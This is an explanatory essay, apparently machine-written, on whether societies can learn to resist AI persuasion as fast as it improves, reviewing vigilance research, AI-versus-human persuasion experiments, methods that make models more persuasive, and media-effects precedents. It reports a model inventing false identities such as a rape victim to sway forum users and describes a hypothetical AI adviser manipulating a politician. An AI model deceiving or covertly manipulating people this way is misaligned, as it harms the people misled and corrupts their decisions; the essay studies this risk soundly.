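# Can societies learn to resist AI persuasion as fast as it improves?

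## What is the disagreement about adapting to AI persuasion?

Researchers and commentators disagree about whether experience with persuasive AI systems will make people harder to persuade. Some expect it will, much as shoppers learn to be skeptical of sales pitches. Others expect the systems to change faster than people can learn. An AI persuader is an AI system that changes what people believe or do through text or speech, whether or not anyone told it to. Examples include a chatbot that a political campaign has instructed to win votes and an ordinary assistant whose answers happen to shift its users' opinions about a tax. Population adaptation is a fall in a population's susceptibility to a kind of persuasion, through individual learning, learning from others, or new institutions and tools. The adaptation lag is the time between the arrival of a persuasion technique and widespread resistance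 to it.

Suppose a company runs one chatbot for ten million people, who each talk to it alone and never see anyone else's conversations. After some months, a few users notice that the chatbot tends to flatter them just before recommending something, and they start to discount the flattery. The company then replaces the model with a better one, which flatters less and argues well. It is unclear whether those few users are any safer than they were at the start, or whether the rest learned anything.

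### The argument that people will adapt

Nobody has given this argument a canonical form, but its parts fit together roughly as follows.

1. People are not gullible by default. They check what others tell them.
2. People learn how persuaders work, and a tactic loses much of its force once they recognise it.
3. Persuaders compete, so people also hear the opposing case and hear rivals expose each other.
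4. Forecasts of great harm from AI persuasion mostly hold people's behaviour fixed while the AI improves.
5. Therefore those forecasts overstate the harm.

The claim about gullibility comes from cognitive science. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, that guard against misinformation from other people. Some of these mechanisms assess whether the speaker knows the subject (competence) and means to share what she knows honestly (benevolence). Others assess the content. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind, and if the sentence conflicts with them, the listener has to choose which to doubt. For example, a listener who thinks Gil is a doctor, and then hears from Lucy that Gil is 22, has to doubt either what Lucy said or that Gil has a medical degree.

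Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with ordinary trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber 2013) defends the stronger thesis that this vigilance is largely what makes speakers honest.

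Some older experiments seemed to show the reverse. As Sperber and colleagues recount, Daniel Gilbert's group showed participants statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed each statement before they could doubt it. But when Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) used statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Together, the results support the view that people are vigilant, but they check less when they do not care, so an AI might do much of its persuading on matters its listeners care little about.

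Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, presented the thesis to a wider public in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). Virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, according to *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, his page on the book. In a 2024 interview with the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he argued that other great apes are more sceptical than humans, and rejected the common picture of an arms race in which gullible ancestors slowly learned to doubt. A chimpanzee, for example, generally ignores a human who points to where something is. Humans could accept many more messages because they became able to check them. He thinks that their main error today is to reject accurate information. He also appears in 80,000 Hours' 2025 compilation, *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, as the guest who explains why even a superhuman AI would not be very persuasive.

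Mercier's interviewer objected that human vigilance may be in the same position as human taste, which evolved to pick out a healthy diet and now faces snacks engineered by thousands of food scientists. Mercier granted the mismatch but thought it modest, since even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because people become overweight through a small surplus repeated every day. A small, steady influence on opinion could add up in the same way.

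Vigilance explains why people start out with some protection, but explaining why that protection should grow requires an account of learning. The standard one is Friestad and Wright's *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994). Persuasion knowledge is what a person knows about persuaders' aims and tactics, and about how to respond to them. The model's central mechanism is the change-of-meaning principle: once people recognise something as a tactic, it means something different to them. Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* illustrate the principle with modern cases. When a car salesman says that he must check the price with his manager, a first-time buyer hears a fact about the dealership, while a buyer who recognises the tactic hears a reason for caution. Adults keep acquiring such knowledge for as long as marketers invent new tactics, which makes consumers "moving targets". *Consumer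 Persuasion Knowledge as Dynamic Capability* (2021) also treats this knowledge as a capability that people keep adapting with experience.

The blog essay *Always Account for Adaptation* states the premises about competition and forecasts most fully. Its main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. In early March 2020, the blogger stood among unmasked shoppers in a Helsinki supermarket and expected the virus to spread through a society that would hardly react. The next week the bean shelf was empty, and most countries went on to respond, many aggressively. People remember the period more for the response than for the disease. The blogger expects AI persuasion to follow the same pattern, with clumsy and expensive adjustments causing much of the damage.

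The essay also contains a short argument about evidence that deserves spelling out. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true, after someone hears a convincing argument for it, equal the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio:

P(convincing argument | claim true) ÷ P(convincing argument | claim false)

If human advocates can find a convincing argument for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a listener who starts at even odds should move to 4 to 1 in favor of a claim after hearing a convincing argument for it. If an AI can produce a convincing argument for 99% of true claims and 99% of false ones, its arguments should not move the listener at all. If everyone knows that such an AI exists, its arguments stop working on anyone who reasons this way. People would rely instead on experience, trusted experts and friends, as they already do with advertising, and AIs would have to offer real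 evidence to persuade them.

The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that listeners know they are dealing with such a system and can feel drawn to an argument's conclusion without accepting it. Ignoring every AI argument also has a drawback, because listeners would miss the sound ones.

The blogger says adaptation could fail if AI capabilities are secret, concentrated in few hands and very sudden. A reader replying below the essay disputes that openness is enough, because plenty of people have no idea what current models can do even though nobody is hiding it. The reader describes a streamer who had recently played through an AI-generated quiz on air and kept praising the writing. Apart from the reader, only one person in the chat seemed to notice or care. This is only an anecdote, but it points to a weakness in the Bayesian argument. The argument applies only to people who know about the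 capability, and that knowledge spreads unevenly.

### The argument that adaptation will fall short

The opposing side can accept that people are vigilant and that they learn. Its claims concern what is different about AI.

1. Speed: AI persuaders improve faster than people learn to resist them.
2. Evasion of cues: AI persuaders can shed the signs by which people recognise them.
3. One-by-one targeting: an AI persuader can work on each person separately, with a different approach for each.
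4. Therefore resistance will often come too late, attach to signs that have gone, or stay with the one person who learned it.

Any one of the three claims about AI could be true while the other two are false, and each would call for a different remedy.

The best-known case that AI persuaders may learn faster than their audiences is Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, an essay Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in the days of GPT-3, before there were good chatbots. He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, leaving societies somewhat worse at reasoning together, but not massively so. He also gave reasons why the balance might shift further towards persuasion. One was that such shifts happen often, as between weapons and armour over the centuries. Another was that although people have learned to resist earlier propagandists, those propagandists learned from noisy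 and delayed signals, whereas an AI system can learn constantly from the whole population at once.

A cue is a recognisable feature of a message or source that people use to judge it, such as clumsy grammar in a fraudulent email. In *Can AI persuade us?*, Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan of the University of Bath point out that AI text tends to be more grammatical, denser in information and better organised than human writing, and that readers take these qualities as signs of expertise. Old cues may therefore mislead people as well as disappear. The researchers add that familiarity with AI systems does not consistently help people detect AI text, and that people who know such text is common may still judge it by its fluency. This is sometimes called the recognition-behaviour gap. If the gap is wide, the change-of-meaning principle fails at its second step, because buyers who recognise a tactic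 still buy.

Jacob Teeny, a marketing researcher, calls the new targeting an "industrialization of influence". In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI mastering the art of persuasion*, he explains that each person could receive a message tailored as closely as one from a seller who had all the relevant information about them. Kokotajlo imagined the next step, a system that has seen millions of conversations with similar people and can predict which sequence of prompts, sympathy and changes of subject will leave half of them more willing to agree a week later, compared with a tenth without it. Those figures are invented for illustration, and the underlying problem does not depend on them. When every victim meets a different approach, a warning from one may not describe anything another will see.

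In a more pessimistic picture, persuasion hardly looks like persuasion. A busy politician might have an AI adviser that has been right for years. It once warned against a decision, she overruled it, and the mistake cost her state a fortune. Now it tells her that a long-serving human aide is working against her. The staff memos and policy reports that seem to confirm this also passed through AI systems, and when she asks for the other side of the story, she gets a weak version of it. In the terms of Sperber and colleagues, the adviser passes every check on competence, but a long record of competence is little evidence of benevolence in this case. Checking the content is no more reliable, because the beliefs against which she tests the accusation came partly from the same adviser. There is also no persuasive tactic for her to recognise. Distrusting the adviser would put her at a daily disadvantage,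 because rivals who trust theirs would move faster.

There are three objections to this story. The first is that human technical advisers also have biases and agendas, and democracies have survived them. The second is that developers probably won't leave their systems' answers on the largest questions unrestricted. The third is that the problem may be the temptation to defer to a very competent system, which shouldn't be called "persuasion". The reply to the first is that human advisers reach few decision-makers and leave most of the thinking to them, while an AI adviser could serve thousands of officials at once and also summarise what they read. Much therefore depends on how capable the AI is and how much of the job people hand over. The reply to the third is that the definition of an AI persuader given above includes this case, since the system changes what the politician believes.

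Multiple independent AI advisers might weaken a persuasive AI's influence over a person, which again relies on the competition premise. But the advisers might share an interest in keeping quiet or have no way to contradict each other, and a person who hears two brilliant systems disagree may stay with the one she already trusts.

Part of the disagreement is about how much people would still trust a corrupted AI model. Tom Stafford suggested in his newsletter that people would learn to mistrust AI sources that proved unreliable. A reader doubted this, arguing that people who fear the "bad" side keep trusting whatever seems to defend the "good" one. The two agreed that they differed over how much trust would remain, and that how to estimate it was the open problem.

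### Three layers of adaptation

Both arguments speak of "people" learning, which hides three processes that run at different speeds.

Individual learning is the most direct way to adapt. A person encounters a tactic, finds out that it misled them, and responds differently next time. How fast they learn depends on how often they encounter the tactic and how soon and how clearly they see the result. Someone who buys a useless gadget knows within a day, but a person may never find out whether they were misled when their view of a foreign war shifts over forty conversations.

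Learning from others can be much quicker, because one victim can warn a thousand people who have not yet met the tactic. Warnings travel at the pace of conversation and news, but the victim has to notice the tactic and be able to describe it, and listeners have to recognise it when they meet it. Learning from others can also mislead. Sperber and colleagues observe that reputations and rumours often spread only because they are already widespread, and that people seldom ask whether ten friends who repeat a claim all got it from one source. Vigilance works best face to face, and its mechanisms "are not geared to filtering information transmitted on such a large scale".

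They conclude that a whole population needs institutions to stay vigilant. Their examples include courts that cross-examine witnesses, professional certificates, peer review in science, and search engines that rank pages by how many others link to them. Institutions and tools are usually slow to start, because people have to agree on a rule, fund it and get others to comply. Once in place, they protect even people who haven't learned to resist persuasion themselves. Software can be quicker, because a developer can update a filter on millions of devices overnight. Advances in AI may also improve the filter along with the persuader. *Always Account for Adaptation* mentions C2PA, a technical standard for recording where an image or video came from, and predicts that people will go back to relying on trusted journalists until such tools mature.

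The three claims about AI do not apply equally to these layers. Targeting does the most harm to learning from others. The loss of cues hurts individuals but may not affect a system of certified sources, since a certificate does not depend on how a text reads. Speed matters for every layer, but least where a defence works without anyone knowing the technique in advance.

### Discernment and general suspicion

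A population can become less susceptible to misleading messages by getting better at telling them from honest ones, or by trusting all messages less. Distinguishing the two requires measuring how people respond to honest messages as well.

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest message | Gains accurate information | Loses accurate information |
| Misleading message | Comes away misled | Avoids being misled |

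Discernment is the ability to tell misleading messages from honest ones, while general suspicion is a greater readiness to reject any message. Suppose a woman hears 100 honest and 100 misleading messages, and accepts 80 of the honest ones and 50 of the misleading ones, a gap of 30. If she becomes more suspicious in general, she may accept 50 honest and 20 misleading messages. She now accepts less than half as many misleading messages, but she also rejects 30 more honest ones, so the gap is still 30. If her discernment improves instead, she may accept 80 honest and 20 misleading messages, and the gap doubles to 60. An experiment that tested her only on misleading messages would give the same result for both changes.

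This is why *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) treats resistance and discernment as separate requirements for reducing harm from AI persuasion. The paper studies a training exercise of about fifteen minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. *Beyond Skepticism*, an article in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports four studies in which drawing on knowledge of how persuasion works could make a message more credible, although most earlier research had assumed that such knowledge goes together with suspicion. A buyer who knows how sellers operate can also recognise when one is being fair. Mercier thinks that people already reject too much and that a general rise in suspicion would make this problem worse.

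### What "keeping pace" could mean

The strictest standard is that harm never rises, because resistance grows fast enough to cancel each improvement in AI persuasion. Hardly anyone on either side expects this. A looser standard lets harm rise and then fall as people catch up. The COVID comparison follows this pattern, and *Always Account for Adaptation* accepts that the response will be clumsy, costly and imperfect. This standard may be reasonable for fraud, since a society can recover from a bad year.

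The remaining standard, which Kokotajlo's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk relies on, is that people be protected before an irreversible decision is made. He argues that the date of an AI takeover, for practical purposes, is the day it becomes too late to reduce the risk, which may come well before anything visible happens. Even a mild, temporary decline in public reasoning could therefore do lasting damage if it came while governments were deciding how to control AI. The same is true on a smaller scale of a war or a constitutional referendum. If people take three years to adapt, that is fast enough for someone who asks only that harm eventually fall, but it could be ruinous when a decision is due in two years. The two sides may therefore agree about how people learn and still disagree about whether they learn fast enough.

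The adaptation argument would be stronger if people with long experience of AI advisers were harder to mislead than newcomers of similar age and education, while still accepting honest advice. It would also be stronger if resistance to one model carried over to its successor, and if users abandoned unreliable advisers, including those that shared their politics. The opposing argument would be stronger if each new model persuaded experienced users as much as the last one had, if people were still persuaded after correctly identifying the tactic, or if warnings helped only those who had met the exact approach described. A fall in persuasion would favour neither argument until someone had checked whether honest messages had also become less persuasive. A lack of public disasters is ambiguous too, because it could mean that people resisted or that hardly anyone had seriously tried to mislead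 them.

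## How persuasive is AI now, and how fast is it improving?

How fast people need to learn to resist AI persuasion depends partly on how persuasive AI systems already are and how quickly they are improving at it. Researchers estimate both from experiments on paid volunteers, and most of these experiments follow the same design.

### How a persuasion experiment works

A participant reads a political statement, for example that the government should raise a certain tax, and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. The participant then has a text conversation with a persuader, human or AI, who argues for the statement, and afterwards rates it again. A control group, which the researchers pick at random, rates the same statements but talks about something unrelated or has no conversation. The persuasive effect is

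average second rating of the persuaded group − average second rating of the control group

Suppose both groups start at 40, the persuaded group ends at 54 and the control group ends at 42. The effect is 12 points, not 14, because the control group moved two points without anyone persuading them.

An average effect of 12 points could mean that everyone moved by 12 points, or that a quarter of people moved by 48 and the rest did not move. A persuasion rate measures more directly how many people changed their minds. It is the share of people persuaded by a message, among those who received it and did not already agree.

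### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI and human persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policy proposals. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from information. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

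The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the 87 best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations, and 56 competitive debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, and everyone else argued the same ones. The best persuaders in each skilled group won prizes of up to £1,000.

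| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (points above control) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | About 8 more hours, with coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

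AI was more persuasive than every human group. The most persuasive individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, about 4 points below the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. These figures slightly overstate the share who were persuaded, because a few of these people would have switched anyway.

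Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had outperformed them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5). The table makes the coaching look even less effective than it was, because the last two leads come from slightly different calculations. Calculated the same way, AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

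Limiting the AI's message length and speed worked much better. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

### Why volume matters

The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable it was or how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply. However, the restriction changed the length, the speed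 and the number of claims together, so the effect of the claims alone is unknown.

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little evidence, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a given listener. People may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. They could learn to ignore that sign, but if the claims work as evidence, resisting them means discounting evidence, some of it true.

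Participants' epistemic vigilance (see the previous section) did little to help them notice false claims, at least on the subjects and at the pace of these conversations. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

The results also bear on the argument that competing persuaders will expose one another. Human advocates probably can't match AI by studying its methods, since a debater who knows what the AI would write still can't type it in time. The experiment was somewhat harder for people than real life, because the researchers disabled pasting and did not let people type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers would do better, and one with an AI assistant would do better still. In speech, AI would lose some of its advantage, because nobody can listen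 to 294 words in a second. In text, though, competing persuaders may have to be AIs themselves to protect people.

### Donations, and what remains months later

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. This is good evidence that AI can change what people do as well as what they tell a researcher, but giving away part of a £1 windfall is an easy decision.

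In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on what the donors did with a new £1 bonus.

A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, and much may depend on how often people talk to a persuasive AI. The researchers did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. The fading also does not mean that people have learned to resist persuasion, since someone who has drifted back to an old opinion may be just as easy to persuade the next time.

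### What makes one model more persuasive than another

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared 19 models in conversations with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They wanted to know how a developer or campaign could make a model more persuasive.

Making the model bigger helps a little. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with an increase of about 1.6 points in its persuasive effect. At that rate, a model trained with a hundred times the computation of the largest ones at the time would be only about 3.2 points more persuasive than they were.

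Post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text, can have a larger effect. OpenAI's March 2025 GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which was about the same size. The researchers also did their own post-training, using 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would persuade a person most. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the best prediction. This method added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models. It raised one small model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. A group that could never afford to build a leading model could use the same method.

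Training models to imitate successful conversations, by contrast, made no significant difference. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite with written messages. In an experiment with 835 Americans, training a small model to imitate persuasive texts made it more persuasive, by 0.3 standard deviations, and further training to prefer the better of two arguments added nothing. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because the researchers in the second had first trained their model on conspiracy texts so that it would stop refusing to persuade. Both studies found that modest extra training can make a small model more persuasive, but their results differ on which kind of training works.

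Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence, rather than to be as persuasive as possible, also raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Combining the best model, instructions and training would give an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

These gains came with a loss of accuracy. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its accuracy was also 12.5 percentage points lower than the August version's. Falsehood itself did not seem to persuade people, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that models that keep adding facts may eventually run out of reliable ones. If so, fact-checkers would find the most errors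 in the claims of the most persuasive AI systems, but they would still have to reach people who had not noticed those errors themselves.

### How persuasiveness has changed over time

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) is the best summary of the evidence on older models. It pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared human persuaders with models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the models and humans were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, but results varied widely between studies.

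AI has probably become more persuasive, but some of the apparently rapid progress between the meta-analysis and the 2026 results came from letting the models hold conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a clear path from parity with ordinary people to beating the best human persuaders available. Seven of the twelve comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single written message, whereas the newer experiments used conversations. In the 19-model study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

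In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used conversations to test seven models from 2025 in a study of 19,145 people. They mainly measured the share of participants who ended up on the persuader's side. In August 2025, four chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a video campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. Earlier research in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive.

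In November 2025 they tested newer models from three of the four companies. The effects were mostly lower than in August, but the newer models were not necessarily less persuasive, because the design had changed. The November chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view, whereas each August chatbot argued for a fixed side. Grok 4 was in both experiments and also scored lower in November, so it can serve as a rough baseline. If the gap between another company's models and Grok 4 changed, the new design is less likely to be the reason. For the minimum wage, the comparison is as follows.

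| Company | Lead over Grok 4, August 2025 (points) | Lead over Grok 4, November 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.2 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 6.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Google | 1.4 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 2.9 (Gemini 3) |
| OpenAI | −1.0 (GPT-4.1) | 3.8 (GPT-5) |

All three companies gained on Grok 4, by 1.5 to 4.8 points. The margin of error on each gain is around 5 points, so none is conclusive on its own, and if Grok 4 scored low by chance in November, all three gains would be inflated. The table is consistent with an improvement of a few points from one model to the next, but it doesn't establish one.

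No long-running series appears to give each new generation of models the same persuasion test. The two versions of GPT-4o allow one clean comparison, which shows a gain of 3.5 points in seven months. The 2026 experiments against experts come fairly close to a series, since they used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, on the same ten proposals. Opus 4.6 consistently did best, which suggests that newer models are still improving. But the average effect of the AI persuaders stayed at around 13 or 14 points across experiments that ran from October 2025 into the spring of 2026. Together, these results suggest that leading models gain roughly a few points a year on such tests, unevenly, with jumps when a company changes its post-training. They are also consistent with almost no recent growth.

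### General capability is growing much faster

Other AI abilities have been improving at a very different rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR's earlier estimate, which Chen and colleagues cite, was a doubling every seven months over the previous six years.

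Persuasion may not improve at the same rate as other AI capabilities. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research organisation Epoch AI finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and a model can therefore practise on millions of problems. Progress is less impressive where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

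Persuasion lies somewhere in between. No program can confirm that an argument would convince a given person, but a second rating or a donation can, though it takes some of that person's time. Collecting these signals is slow and expensive for a university, but a company with millions of users could collect similar ones as a by-product of its service. This is the fast learning loop that Kokotajlo worried about. Hackenburg and colleagues did not release most of their transcripts, partly because a record of how much each person's view changed could help someone train a more persuasive model.

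A time horizon can keep doubling indefinitely, but a rating stops at 100. If participants start at 40 on average, an effect of 13 points can double only twice, because the average can rise by at most 60 points. On this scale, the measured effect would eventually level off even if a model's skill kept growing steadily.

### Is there a ceiling?

In their 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues expected AI to keep getting more persuasive in the near future, but they named several limits. Training ever larger models is expensive, there may be a psychological limit to how far people can be persuaded, and few people may want to sit through a long, dense political discussion outside a paid survey.

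If AI's advantage comes mainly from how many claims it makes, people's reading speed would also keep it from becoming much more persuasive than it is now. Roughly tripling the claims per conversation, from 12 to 37, added about 4 points to its persuasive effect. If tripling them again added another 4 points, the AI would need to make more than 110 claims. In its present style, that would mean replies of nearly 900 words and more than 5,000 words over a typical conversation. Most people would need over twenty minutes to read that much, which is longer than the whole conversation lasts now.

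But AI may also persuade in ways that don't depend on the volume of information. Chen and colleagues found that instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's persuasive effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. They also had another AI model rate the conversations. In those ratings, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with people changing their minds, while suggesting something concrete to do, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association of any tactic. These are only correlations, and the chatbots may have made such suggestions mostly to people who were already changing their minds. Still, a limit on how much people can read would not restrict a model that persuades in some other way.

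Experiments may also understate how persuasive models can be. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, compares two tests of GPT-4o based on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's own test, contractors rated the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly posted its arguments on the forum, its accounts reached about the 98th percentile at changing users' minds. The model also invented identities there, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Because the first test measured ratings and the second measured changed minds, the gap between the results does not show how much the first test missed. But false identities can be persuasive, and a university experiment would rarely allow them.

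Published research also always lags behind the newest models. Linch nevertheless rates AI's current persuasive ability as only between an ordinary person's and an average professional's, mainly because so little effect is visible outside experiments. This rating covers persuasion in a broad sense, including building relationships and shaping what a whole public pays attention to.

The case for a ceiling on AI persuasiveness is fairly good for a single text conversation with a stranger about a policy, which is what the experiments measure. Some of the most worrying cases are different, such as an AI adviser that a politician has consulted every day for years. It does not need to fit 110 claims into fifteen minutes, and it can wait until she is undecided. No experiment described here lasted long enough to show how persuasive such an adviser already is, or whether the next model would be more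 persuasive.

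## Did people learn to resist radio, television and other new media?

Critics feared what radio, tabloid newspapers and cable television would do to public opinion when each was new. Evidence that audiences became harder to persuade as they got used to these media would be a good precedent for the adaptation argument. Researchers have measured how much several of these media changed votes. They have much less evidence on whether the effects shrank as audiences gained experience, and most of it suggests they did not.

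DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) recount in *Persuasion* that early writers, who had seen the growth of mass advertising and wartime propaganda, were pessimistic about citizens' ability to resist. In the 1940s, researchers followed American voters through whole presidential campaigns and found that very few switched parties. For decades afterwards, most scholars believed that mass communication had "minimal effects". But the 1940s surveys could not show how people would have voted without the campaigns, so they do not establish that the public had learned to resist propaganda. When later researchers found better comparisons, they found sizeable effects, including from broadcasts of the 1930s.

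### How a natural experiment works

Comparing people who watch a channel with people who don't is misleading, because viewers choose what to watch. In 2000, 37.5% of Fox News viewers called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of other Americans. Fox News may have converted some of its viewers, or Republicans may have preferred the channel.

Researchers can get around this problem with a natural experiment, in which a medium reaches some places and not others for reasons unrelated to politics. For example, a hill may block a radio signal, or one cable company may sign a contract a year before a neighbouring one. Researchers compare how the two sets of places voted. They also check earlier elections, because the comparison is unsound if the places that later received the channel were already shifting towards its politics.

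The result is an effect on everyone in a place, including people who never tuned in. To find out how many members of the audience changed their minds, researchers calculate the persuasion rate, which the previous section described in words. As DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it, without their conversion to a percentage, the formula is

f = (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

- f is the persuasion rate.
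- y_T and y_C are the shares of people who do what the message urges, such as voting for a party, in the places the medium reached (T) and in the comparison places (C).
- e_T and e_C are the shares who received the message. e_C can be above zero, because some people in the comparison places may get the channel by satellite.
- y_0 is the share who would have acted that way without any message, so 1 − y_0 is the share left to persuade.

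Suppose a radio station supports a party. In places that receive the station, the share of people who listen is 30 percentage points higher than elsewhere, and the party's vote share is 1.2 points higher. Without the station, 40% would have voted for the party. The persuasion rate is (0.012 / 0.30) × (1 / 0.60), or about 6.7%. Among every 1,000 people, 300 are extra listeners, 180 of those did not already support the party, and the station won over 12 of the 180.

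A message can have a high persuasion rate even if it changes few votes. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout by only one percentage point, but it reaches only 10% of voters, and 80% of them would have voted anyway. Its persuasion rate is 50%, because it persuades half of the remaining people it reaches to vote.

However, the formula counts only net changes. The station might have won over 18 people and driven away 6 of its party's own supporters, which also leaves 12 extra votes, but in that case it persuaded 10% of the people it could have persuaded. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, call the usual assumption "no backlash" and show that when it fails, net changes give only a lower bound on the persuasion rate. So if more people start reacting against the message, the audience can seem to have become harder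 to persuade. Their earlier paper, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, shows that the commonly used measure often overstates the true rate for other reasons. Published persuasion rates are therefore best read as rough estimates.

### Fox News

The Fox News Channel began broadcasting in October 1996, with political coverage to the right of the other main networks. It spread unevenly because each local cable company had to agree to carry it. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had the channel by 2000. Much of the variation came from the timing of business deals. TCI signed early, and by November 2000 the company that had bought it offered Fox News in 32.5% of its towns, compared with 7.5% for Adelphia, which signed late.

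Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in similar towns without it. These towns had not been moving towards the Republicans before the channel existed. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News shifted about 200,000 votes nationwide, including nearly 10,800 in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes.

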